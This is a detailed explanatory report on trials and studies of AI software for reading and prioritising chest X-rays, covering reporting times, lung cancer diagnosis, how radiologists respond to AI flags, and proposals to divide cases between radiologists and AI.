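The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* in March 2026, followed patients after their X-rays had been reported. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested for adults between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen weekdays, Qure.ai's qXR software alerted reporting staff to X-rays it suspected were abnormal so that they could read those first. These days accounted for 45,987 X-rays, and the other 47,339 came from days with the usual queue. Reporting staff had the AI's marks on both kinds of day, so only the reading order differed.

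The two main outcomes were the time from the X-ray to a CT scan and the time to a diagnosis of lung cancer. The researchers followed patients until June 2025, and 558 of them were diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Median time from the X-ray to | With prioritisation | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
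| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| CT scan, if the X-ray was coded for a CT referral | 6 days | 7 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ significantly either.

The median CT scan came later than the median cancer diagnosis because the CT figure includes every patient who had a scan for any reason, such as a visit to the emergency department months later. Most of these patients did not have cancer. Their unrelated scans could hide an effect on the relevant ones, so the researchers also looked at scans within 14 days and at X-rays coded for a CT referral. They found no difference in either analysis.

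The estimate for time to CT is more precise than the one for time to diagnosis. After allowing for chance, prioritisation could have shortened the time to CT by at most 7%. For the time to diagnosis, the data are compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of ten days, so they could have missed a gain of a few days.

Prioritisation may have slightly increased the share of patients who had a CT within 14 days. The share was 3.4% (1,452 of 42,833) with prioritisation and 3.0% (1,314 of 44,112) with the usual queue. If prioritisation had moved some scans from the third week to the second, the median time among early scans might not have changed, because the added scans would have been among the slowest in that group. But the trial was not designed to compare these shares, and the difference was about four patients per thousand.

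The trial's interim results, which its lead, Nick Woznitza, presented at a conference in late 2024, had looked better. They covered 68,647 X-rays. Carey, in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, reports a median time to CT of 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, and a median time to urgent referral of 10 days with prioritisation and 14 without. The article gives the reduction in time to CT as a significant 27%, although the medians differ by only 16%. The larger figure may come from a different kind of average. Even in these interim results, the time to diagnosis did not differ significantly, and the median was slightly longer with prioritisation (33.5 days against 30).

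The final figures deserve far more weight than the interim ones. The final analysis included 13,347 CT scans, compared with 2,750 in the interim analysis. Both interim medians were much shorter than the final 53 days because many patients had not yet had their scan by then.

### Why faster reports did not bring earlier diagnoses

The 13 hours saved were equal to about 1% of the 46-day wait that followed. Even if patients had been diagnosed a full 13 hours sooner, the difference would have been far too small for this trial to detect.

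The 13 hours may also be an overestimate. Sorting the invented queue of 100 X-rays did not change the average wait, but in the trial the typical wait fell across all X-rays, flagged or not. X-rays from prioritised days may have overtaken unread ones from ordinary days, which would shorten the wait for the first group and lengthen it for the second.

After the report, patients still had to wait for later steps that the trial did not change. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, listing telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting of specialists. A report that arrives on Tuesday evening instead of Wednesday morning does not bring the CT forward if the next free slot is a week on Friday.

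England's national lung cancer pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 172 patients had a same-day CT, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without. Within 72 hours, 241 patients with prioritisation and 236 without had had a CT.

Some patients with the most obvious cancers may have had little to gain from the software moving their X-rays up the worklist. On both kinds of day, the radiographers who took the X-rays could mark an abnormal image for immediate attention, and local rules allowed staff to review it straight away. Poor detection is a less likely explanation, because the software had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer.

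The number of flags probably limited the gain. The researchers did not report what share of X-rays the software flagged, but their review of disagreements includes 19,215 X-rays that it flagged for an opacity, which is 21% of all X-rays in the trial. The true share must be higher, because this count leaves out X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist fully agreed and those flagged only for other findings. The software therefore flagged at least 34 X-rays for every patient diagnosed with lung cancer.

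Faster reporting combined with faster access to CT shortened the time to diagnosis in radioX, an earlier trial by members of the same team. Radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial used no AI, and it had only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Because both steps changed at once, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

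Two British evaluations of AI could not separate its effect from that of other changes made at the same time, and neither had a control group. In one, the time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after a Scottish hospital introduced AI, but the hospital also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the pathway. In the other, the time from X-ray to CT at a hospital trust fell from 6 days to 3.6, but the trust also extensively redesigned its pathway. The LungIMPACT researchers left the rest of the pathway unchanged so that they could measure the effect of sorting alone.

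Missing a cancer delayed diagnosis far more than the X-ray's place in the worklist did. The median time to diagnosis was 177 days when both the AI and the radiologist had called the X-ray normal, compared with 38 days when both had called it abnormal.

### A tenfold drop in Singapore

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight experienced radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival without AI, then at least four weeks later from a list that the AI had sorted into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal. Mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

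The sorted queue can't take the credit for most of this, because normal X-rays sped up almost as much as critical ones.

| Mean turnaround | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (28 X-rays) | 711 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Urgent (442) | 926 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Nonurgent (169) | 897 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Normal (415) | 826 minutes | 88 minutes |

Changing only the order would have made normal X-rays wait longer. But in the second session, the radiologists also had to use a tool that turned the AI's findings into a draft report. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

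Faster reporting explains only part of the drop in turnaround. The mean time per report fell by 77%, which would have cut turnaround from 876 minutes to about 200. The rest of the drop probably reflects different working conditions. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reporting session, not from when the X-ray was taken. A mean of 876 minutes is more than 14 hours, so the first session must have included long breaks or other work. In the second session, the radiologists went through a saved set of X-rays. They always did the session with AI last, so practice and memory of the cases may also have helped.

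The second session allows a rough estimate of how much time sorting saved. Critical X-rays took 42 minutes in the sorted queue. In an unsorted queue moving at the same pace, they would have taken about as long as the average X-ray, 82 minutes. Sorting therefore accounts for around 40 minutes of the total 669-minute drop for critical patients. The estimate rests on only 28 critical X-rays, but it is close to the saving in the Hamburg simulation.

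*Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes an experiment by Nam and colleagues, separate from their screening trial, that found a similar gain. With a sorted list, the time to report critical X-rays fell from 56 minutes to 11, but the time for urgent X-rays, the next category down, fell only from 35 minutes to 31.

### Emergencies

A difference of forty minutes matters little to someone who will wait weeks for a cancer diagnosis, but it can matter a great deal to someone with a pneumothorax. A large pneumothorax can quickly become life-threatening, and a doctor can drain the air at the bedside as soon as someone recognises the condition.

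*Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes a test of HealthPNX, a pneumothorax alert tool, in which three experienced radiologists read 588 X-rays. The average time to diagnosis was 8 minutes with prioritisation and 69 without. The software took 22 seconds to assess an X-ray and send an alert. The time another hospital could save depends on how long X-rays wait in its queue, and a department that already reads emergency X-rays within ten minutes would gain almost nothing.

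A narrow alert like this also does little harm to other patients. The pneumothorax search at Northwestern, described earlier, would have raised about one alert a day. Moving one X-ray a day to the front delays the others by a few minutes at most.

Treating doctors often look at an emergency X-ray themselves before the report arrives. They will usually spot a large pneumothorax, so faster reports should help most with subtle ones. Baltruschat and colleagues argue that the longer the wait for a report, the more often the treating doctor has to rule out an urgent finding alone, and the more easily a subtle one goes unnoticed.

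Studies of CT scans suggest that prioritisation saves the most time when nobody expects the urgent finding. Routine CTs of patients with cancer sometimes show an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, but these scans wait in a slow queue because no one has marked them as urgent. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* reports that the median turnaround for correctly flagged clots fell from several days to 91 minutes with AI prioritisation. For bleeding in the brain, where emergency departments already treat the scan as urgent, it reports that the mean turnaround fell only slightly, from 75 minutes to 69.

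In stroke care, a team is standing by to act on an alert. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study of software that detects a blocked large artery in the brain. With the software, the team heard about the blockage 22 minutes sooner, and doctors began the procedure to reopen the artery 23 minutes sooner. Treatment thus sped up by about as much as the alert did, whereas the 13 hours saved in LungIMPACT did not measurably speed up patients' care. The stroke figures come from a comparison with standard care in one group of patients, so other changes may have contributed.

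The time saved also depends on how the software intervenes. Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of AI triage across several kinds of scan. Software that reordered the list cut turnaround by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Reordering takes effect without any further decision, whereas busy radiologists can easily ignore a notification. Outpatient settings gained more than others, which fits with their longer queues, where moving a scan up saves more time.

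### The Glasgow trial

The other large randomised test of chest X-ray prioritisation is RADICAL, in Glasgow, which used the same Qure.ai software as LungIMPACT. Its main result does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. *The RADICAL Study*, from the University of Glasgow, reports 87,000 X-rays at nine hospitals and lists four papers in preparation.

The three sectors of the health board began using the software at two-month intervals, in random order, so that researchers could compare sectors with and without it over the same months. RADICAL also changed what happened after the report. Normally, the radiologist's report goes to the family doctor, who tells the patient and requests a CT, but in the trial hospital staff could phone the patient directly. Katriona Brooksbank, the health board's head of innovation, told Futurescot that some patients had their CT the same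 day instead of weeks later.

The interviews by Steel and colleagues are consistent with this. Staff thought that patients with suspected cancer were getting a CT within a few days and that fewer suspicious X-rays were turning up in the backlog. Both interviewed patients with lung cancer had been scanned within days. These are impressions from 16 staff members and a handful of patients, and they don't show how much of any improvement came from the sorted queue and how much from the phone call.

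Staff had worried about the phone call beforehand, and one administrator feared "terrifying the life out of a patient" who had not been told to expect a CT. A radiographer later estimated that about 10% of patients rang back in a panic. These calls became rarer after family doctors were reminded to warn patients. Patients interviewed said they would rather have a few anxious days than weeks of uncertainty.

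The software also slowed some readers down. One radiologist estimated reporting 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500 because so many flags needed checking. A loss of that size matters in a busy department because reordering the worklist only shortens some patients' waits by lengthening others', and slower reading then makes everyone wait longer.

RADICAL's main result is still to come, and it may not settle whether patients benefit. The primary outcome is the time to a decision on whether to recommend a CT, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*. LungIMPACT showed that an earlier report need not lead to an earlier scan. The times to the scan itself, diagnosis and treatment will be more informative, if the researchers report them.

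Sorting can also help only the patients whose X-rays the software flags. In the Glasgow tests by Duncan and colleagues, the software missed more than half of the suspicious X-rays at the manufacturer's thresholds, and those would have stayed in the ordinary queue.

### Where prioritisation could pay

The LungIMPACT researchers conclude that hospitals should not use worklist prioritisation for X-rays requested by UK family doctors, because it adds cost and complexity without helping patients. That seems right for hospitals like those in the trial, which reported the typical X-ray within two days but then took weeks to reach a diagnosis. The conclusion applies only to the order of reading, not to other uses of the software. In September 2026, the UK government committed £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English hospital trust by 2029. Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m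 to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* describes the AI as a secondary check for radiologists.

Prioritisation can help more where X-rays wait for weeks. If a patient with a tumour has an X-ray at the back of a month-long backlog, moving it to the front could save most of that month, compared with the 13 hours at stake in LungIMPACT. The department would need a cap on waiting time to protect patients whose tumours the software misses. It would also need enough radiologists to keep up with new X-rays, because they couldn't meet the cap if too many X-rays reached it at once.

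A hospital would do best to give priority to a few conditions that doctors can treat immediately. Hamburg and Changi put pneumothorax in a separate top category, which keeps those patients ahead of the much larger number with an effusion or a possible nodule, whereas a single "abnormal" flag groups them all together.

For suspected cancer, the LungIMPACT researchers propose that staff review each flagged X-ray immediately and, if the reviewer agrees with the flag, arrange follow-up tests before the patient goes home. English family doctors request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year, so if the software flagged 21% of them, staff would have to do more than 450,000 immediate reviews a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but leave more cancers in the ordinary queue.

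Patients also wait for CT scans. If a hospital gives its existing CT slots to patients with flagged X-rays, other patients will wait longer for their scans, including some with cancers that the software missed or that a chest X-ray can't show. To bring some diagnoses forward without delaying others, the hospital would have to add CT capacity as well as sort the X-rays.

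## In daily practice, how often do radiologists follow the flags, and does their trust change?

Radiologists often overrule the software when it flags something but rarely when it doesn't. At three South Korean screening centres, they rejected the flags on more than half of the flagged X-rays but reported a lung abnormality on only 2% of the unflagged ones. Trust can change with use, but the best measurements of this come from studies of CT scans for blood clots. The evidence for chest X-rays is mainly interviews, in which some staff said they had become comfortable overruling the software and others said they had lost confidence in it.

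### What the final report can show

A hospital that uses AI every day keeps both the software's output and the radiologist's report, so researchers can count how often the two disagree. But they can't tell what the radiologist would have written without it, because the radiologist has usually seen the AI's output before finishing the report.

Hospital records can show how often radiologists' reports match the software's flags, but not how often the flags changed those reports. Suppose the software flags a nodule on 100 X-rays and radiologists report one on 60 of them. The flags changed five reports if radiologists would have found 55 of the 60 nodules without help, but 30 reports if they would have found only 30. For the other 40 X-rays, the records don't show whether the radiologist checked the flag and recognised the spot as a nipple, or never looked at the flag.

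Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how often radiologists follow the flags, because most screening X-rays are normal and easy to agree on. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of Lunit's software with radiologists' reports on 3,113 people screened in August 2020. The software and the reports agreed on 86.8% of the X-rays, but nine in ten of those X-rays were normal according to both.

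The software flagged 627 X-rays. The radiologists reported no lung abnormality on 343 of these, and on another 10 they reported a different abnormality from the one the software had flagged. They therefore rejected the AI's result on 56% of flagged X-rays. They reported an abnormality on 59 (2.4%) of the 2,486 unflagged X-rays.

The radiologists may have been right to reject so many flags, since the alert threshold was low and disease is rare in screening. But Kim and colleagues did not check the disputed X-rays against CT scans or a panel of experts, so we can't tell from their figures whether the rejections were correct.

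### Some flags deserve more trust than others

How often radiologists reject the AI's flags depends heavily on the finding. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, tested a commercial product for four findings on X-rays from 1,506 patients at a German university hospital. Two chest specialists, who could see the AI's results, settled every case where the software and the original report disagreed. The software alone made 1,116 positive findings, 1.7 times the 671 that remained after this review.

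| Finding | Flagged by the software | Flags the radiologists rejected | Found by radiologists but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 272 | 189 (69%) | 15 |
| Pneumonia | 422 | 256 (61%) | 13 |
| Nodule | 249 | 173 (69%) | 8 |
| Pleural effusion | 173 | 6 (3%) | 143 |

The software flagged oxygen tubes as nodules and dense breast tissue as pneumonia. It raised few false alarms for effusions but missed almost half of those the radiologists found. It analysed only the frontal image, whereas the radiologists also had a side view, which shows small effusions best. Radiologists using this product should trust a flag for an effusion, but should not rule one out just because the software didn't flag it. They should be wary of any flag for a fracture.

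Kromrey and colleagues describe the final diagnoses as those of radiologists using AI, but radiologists had written the original reports without the software, and the specialists re-read only the disputed cases. The rejection rates therefore show how specialists judge flags when settling disputes, rather than in ordinary assisted reading. A radiologist with a long queue might accept more flags or check fewer of them.

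An older Australian study, *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021), came closer to showing what AI changes in a radiologist's own report. Eleven radiologists used software that checked for 124 findings and showed its results only after the radiologist had first looked at the image. Over six weeks of normal work in late 2020, they reported 2,972 X-rays and recorded what the AI had changed.

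The radiologists agreed completely with the AI on 2,569 X-rays (86.5%) and rejected at least one of its findings on 390 (13%). They said it significantly changed 92 reports (3.1%), changed the patient's management in 43 cases, and led them to recommend more imaging in 29.

These figures depend on the radiologists' own judgement of what counted as a significant change, and nobody checked whether the changes were correct. The study team also included staff from the company that makes the software. Even the radiologists' favourable account implies that about 97 in 100 reports would have been much the same without the AI.

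### The disagreements in LungIMPACT

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* provides the largest set of disagreements, from the LungIMPACT trial of worklist prioritisation. Staff could see the AI's marks when they wrote their reports, which differed from the software's output on 28,261 of 93,326 X-rays (30.3%).

The trial counted any difference in the listed findings as a disagreement. If the software marked an opacity and an enlarged heart and the report mentioned only the opacity, that was a disagreement. Many of the disagreements were probably of this kind. The disputed X-rays included those of 387 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, but the radiologist and the software disagreed over whether the X-ray was normal or abnormal in only 75 of the trial's cancer patients. For most of the 387, both had marked the X-ray as abnormal but differed over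 what the abnormality was.

Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers (radiographers trained to write reports) reviewed 26,505 of the disputed X-rays. They left out 1,756 because the disagreement was of a common, less serious kind and they had already reviewed enough examples.

| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 21,511 | 57 |
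| CT and specialist review for suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
| CT for a nodule | 559 | 52 |
| Referral for another suspected cancer | 52 | 5 |
| Review by a lung specialist | 488 | 11 |
| Other hospital care | 146 | 0 |
| Action by the family doctor | 3,077 | 21 |

The trial's summary reports 6,750 X-rays with findings that needed action, but the table's rows for those findings add up to only 4,994. The difference of 1,756 is exactly the number of unreviewed X-rays, so the higher figure seems to include all of them. Of the reviewed X-rays, 18.8% needed action, and more than half of those needed only the family doctor's attention.

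The original reports may already have mentioned some of the findings that needed action. For example, the reviewers recommended a CT for suspected lung cancer on 672 X-rays, but many of the original reports may have raised the same suspicion and disagreed with the software about something else.

The trial's accuracy figures for opacities don't describe the software's general accuracy. The LungIMPACT paper reports a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of only 40%, but the researchers calculated both from the disputed X-rays alone, leaving out the 65,065 on which the software and the report fully agreed. If none of those had an opacity and the software flagged none of them for one, its specificity would be 87%. Some must have shown opacities that both the software and the report identified, so the true specificity is probably a little lower. Leaving out these X-rays distorts the sensitivity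 too.

The reviewers judged 82% of the nodule flags on disputed X-rays to be false (5,783 of 7,089). Staff said they could dismiss most false flags quickly. Yet 150 of the false flags (2.6%) were on X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with 0.6% for the whole trial. One likely reason is that the reviewers judged each finding separately, so if the software called a large tumour a nodule, they could reject that label and still confirm an opacity on the same X-ray.

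### Did radiologists wrongly dismiss cancers?

Of the 558 patients with lung cancer in the trial, 53 had an abnormal AI result but a normal report. They took much longer to be diagnosed than patients whose AI result and report were both abnormal.

| AI result | Radiology report | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
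| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The researchers counted the AI result as abnormal if the software had flagged anything, so some of the 53 flags may have marked an enlarged heart or a healthy part of the lung. The data therefore don't show that radiologists dismissed 53 correct flags, or that each patient lost about ten weeks as a result. The researchers say they know of only a few cases in which the reporter was definitely wrong, although they have not finished analysing them.

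The ten weeks are also hard to interpret, because the comparison can't separate two possible causes. A normal report can delay diagnosis by giving the family doctor less reason to order a CT. But a cancer that is faint on an X-ray may also be smaller and cause fewer symptoms, so the patient might have waited longer anyway.

The count could also be too low, because the researchers followed the last patients for only about five months. Cancers with a normal report take the longest to be discovered, so they are the most likely to be missing from the count.

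Following up every flag with a CT scan would mean scanning many patients who don't have lung cancer. Reviewers judged 11,284 opacity flags to be false, and 107 of these were on X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. Scanning everyone with such a flag would mean about 105 CT scans for each patient with cancer, and some of the patients with cancer already had an abnormal report for another reason. The researchers suggest using the patient's risk of cancer along with the AI result to decide which dismissed flags to follow up.

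At 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, an outside panel gave X-rays flagged by AI an additional review. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that the hospitals ran AI on 494,688 routine X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026. Doctors selected 4,288 for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 21 patients followed up. Of the 189 patients with enough data, 45.5% were outside the Czech Republic's age range for lung cancer screening, which is 55 to 75.

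The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have missed without the AI. They might have found some or most of them anyway. The extra review could also have found cancers that neither the software nor the first radiologist would have brought to follow-up alone. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is chief technology officer of Carebot, which makes chest X-ray software.

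Kvak also argued that the approach finds cancer earlier, because 44.1% of the newly diagnosed lung cancers were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of those already known or treated. That comparison is weak because known cancers have had more time to spread, so one would expect more of them to be advanced even if the AI had made no difference.

### What staff learn about the software

As people use the software for months and learn how it behaves, their trust in it can fall as well as rise. In Glasgow, Steel and colleagues interviewed 16 hospital staff before the software arrived and 14 of them again at least five months after it did. Everyone remained confident about operating it, but three of the seven radiologists in the second round had no confidence that it could detect signs of lung cancer. Radiologists who reported the most X-rays tended to doubt its value most.

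One of the radiologists' frustrations was that the software could not compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, which most patients had. A shadow that hasn't changed in five years is usually harmless, but the software flags it every time. Another radiologist wanted to see two or three months in which the software found cancers that the radiologist had missed. This radiologist had also seen colleagues who read fewer X-rays arrange a CT because of the AI's result without looking at the image for long enough.

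Staff at the five LungIMPACT hospitals had similar complaints. For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) carried out 34 interviews, 23 of them after the software was in use. Staff worried that false alarms would lead to more CT scans, and noted that the software had no information about the patient's age or medical history. One radiologist described its contribution as "just saying there's a blob there".

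How useful staff found the software also depended on how busy their department was. One hospital had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT scans, and its staff saw little for the AI to improve. The interviews ended in January 2024, about six months after the trial began, so they cover only early use.

Extra checking takes time, as some of the Glasgow radiologists had complained. At the Korean screening centres, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after the software was introduced. Kim and colleagues compared two groups of patients nine months apart, so other changes may have contributed, but the rise persisted when they allowed for differences between radiologists and in the severity of findings. Radiologists read X-rays with an abnormality slightly faster than before.

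Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI chest X-ray software every day for four years. The radiologists described adjusting their trust finding by finding. One said, "We know which findings it's good or weak at", and another had learned which mistakes were common and rechecked those findings. Some thought newly qualified doctors were more likely to accept the AI's output without question.

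That is how a radiologist should use a product like the one in Kromrey's study. But nobody tested whether the Thai radiologists' beliefs about their software were correct. The Thai study also recruited only radiologists with at least three years' experience with AI, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up.

Radiologists can learn easily from false alarms, because they can often see at once that a flag marks a nipple or an oxygen tube. But the consequences of wrongly dismissing a flag may not appear for months, and the patient may by then be in another department. Without feedback on what happened to patients, radiologists could become very good at recognising false alarms and still not know how often they dismiss real disease.

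### Fewer rejected flags on CT scans

The best evidence of changing behaviour comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of pulmonary embolism on CT scans. This task differs from reading a chest X-ray because the radiologist searches hundreds of images for blood clots, and the software reports only whether it has found any. The share of positive flags that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with the software's all-clears in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

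The fall in rejected flags is large as a percentage but involves few patients. For every 100 scans, the software flagged about 11, and radiologists went from rejecting roughly three of those flags to rejecting one. The share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which is too much variation to detect such a small change. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after radiologists started using the software, but they are also a crude measure of whether radiologists were judging flags better.

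A radiologist who agrees with the software more often may make fewer mistakes or more. Suppose the software flags 100 scans each year and 85 of the flags are right. In the first year, the radiologist rejects 30 flags, including all 15 false ones and 15 real clots, which makes 15 mistakes. In the second year, the radiologist rejects only 12. If all 12 are false, the radiologist makes three mistakes by accepting the other three false flags. But if four are false and eight are real clots, the radiologist makes 19 mistakes, even though the rejection rate is the same in both cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that, besides learning and over-reliance, fear of liability for missed clots could have contributed to the fall in rejections.

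Follow-up scans give some evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Among patients who had another CT within 30 days of a rejected flag, the software and the radiologist both found a clot on the second scan in 31%, and neither found one in 65%. These percentages appear to describe only 26 people. The patients probably had a second scan because they were still unwell, and a clot can form between scans, so the 31% isn't an error rate for rejected flags.

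The average also hides different trends among radiologists. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Among the most sceptical radiologists, at the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% in the first year of use to 30% two years later, then rose again to around 50% by the fifth. These were not necessarily the same people each year, and some radiologists received so few flags that one or two decisions could change their rate considerably. Still, the rebound does not fit with everyone gradually coming to rely on the machine.

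Radiologists with quite different habits can also reject flags at similar rates. The software recorded how often radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags. Those who hardly ever looked and those who looked most often each agreed with only 81%. The researchers suggest that those who hardly ever looked ignored the AI, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. Years of experience made no clear difference.

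No published study appears to have followed rejection rates on chest X-rays over several years in the same way. The Korean figures cover a single month, five months after the centres adopted the software. Radiologists there may now accept more or fewer of its flags, and the interviews give reasons to expect either.

### Who is responsible for an overruled flag?

Staff in the English hospitals did not know whether the professional who used the AI or the hospital that bought it would be liable if it contributed to a mistake. Their training made clear that they remained responsible for the report. According to Stavropoulou and colleagues, this made radiographers cautious, and they tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was false. If this is common, some of the agreement with AI in routine data comes from staff protecting themselves.

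In Glasgow, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable doing so and came to think that their legal position was much the same as before. They reasoned that they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. The two studies' findings may differ because the cautious staff interviewed in England were radiographers, not radiologists.

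These interviews record what staff believe about the law, and a court may disagree. In the mock-jury experiment described earlier, jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something the AI had found, but less so when the jurors knew how often the AI's flags were false.

Reviews like those in LungIMPACT could supply that information. Reviewers saw nothing to act on in 21,511 of the disputed X-rays, and 57 of these, or about one in 377, were from patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. In a lawsuit over one such patient, the court would see only that patient's flagged X-ray and would not know about the other 376 unless the hospital had kept count.

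The pressure to agree with the software may grow as it improves. Patients in the Glasgow focus groups did not think liability was a problem yet, but they expected people to become less tolerant of errors as expectations of the AI rose.

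## Should radiologists and AI read together, or divide the cases?

In calculations based on the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, dividing the cases between radiologists and AI led to fewer errors than having radiologists read every case, with or without AI. The form of division closest to routine use lets software report the X-rays that it scores as very likely normal. With cautious thresholds, the software could report about 15–20% of X-rays, but it would also report a few that show serious disease as normal. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the software's results did not affect patients.

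### The case for each side

The argument for reading together is that the radiologist and the AI each have something the other lacks. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, radiologists can correct the AI's mistakes and know things about the patient that it does not. The best evidence for this approach is the Seoul screening trial, in which radiologists using AI found more nodules without making more false referrals.

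Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued the opposite in the July 2025 editorial *Beyond Assistance*. They argue that radiologists who read with AI give it too little weight in some cases and too much in others. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar described this as being "stuck between distrust and dependence." They think giving radiologists and AI separate jobs would avoid both mistakes.

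The editorial describes several ways to divide the work between radiologists and AI. AI can prepare the case before the radiologist interprets the image, for example by collecting the patient's history from the records. Or the radiologist can interpret the image first, and AI can then draft the report and suggest follow-up. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the most promising approach is to send some cases to AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. A hospital could also switch between arrangements, using one overnight and another when teaching residents.

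Rajpurkar worked on both the editorial and the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, so the editorial does not independently confirm the experiment. He also co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. AI assistance may work better with commercial software, as in Seoul, than with the older model in that experiment.

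### Choosing a reader for each score

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out which cases should go to whom. For each AI score, they compared AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, and chose the option with the lowest total cost:

cost per X-ray = *m* × (chance of a miss + ½ × chance of a false alarm) + cost of reading

Here *m* is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm costs about half as much as a miss. They set the cost of reading a case at $10 if a radiologist was involved, roughly what they had paid per patient, and at zero if AI read it alone. Nobody knows the right value of *m*, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

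An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose 100 X-rays have a middling AI score.

| Who reads | Misses | False alarms | Errors, counted as misses | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 30 | 25 | $0 |
| Radiologist alone | 8 | 14 | 15 | $1,000 |
| Radiologist with AI | 8 | 20 | 18 | $1,000 |

Compared with using AI alone, having the radiologist read costs $1,000 more and avoids errors equivalent to ten misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $100. Showing the radiologist the AI's score only adds false alarms, so assisted reading is never the best choice for these X-rays.

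In the experiment, radiologists made fewer errors than the AI when its score was in the middle of the scale. When the score was very low, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists, even when they had the AI's help. Radiologists also didn't read these cases any faster, so involving them cost money and added errors.

For airspace opacity, which the researchers focused on, the best policy left almost all cases to AI if a miss cost less than $100. As the cost of a miss rose, radiologists took on more cases, up to about half, and read most of these without AI. A missed pneumonia could easily cost far more than $100, so the policies that give radiologists about half the cases are probably more relevant. An unassisted radiologist made errors equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The most accurate division resulted in fewer errors and cut the reading cost from $10 to $5 per case.

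If radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly, assisted reading would become much more common once a miss costs more than $100. Even at $10,000, AI alone would handle 21% of cases, because the radiologist would reach the same decision as the AI. The argument for dividing the cases therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the mistakes found in the experiment. If training could correct those mistakes, most cases would be better read together.

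The calculation also covers only one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for nodules will see an airspace opacity too, so leaving only the opacity to AI saves almost no time. AI can save a whole reading only if it is reliable for everything the X-ray might show.

### A second analysis of the same readings

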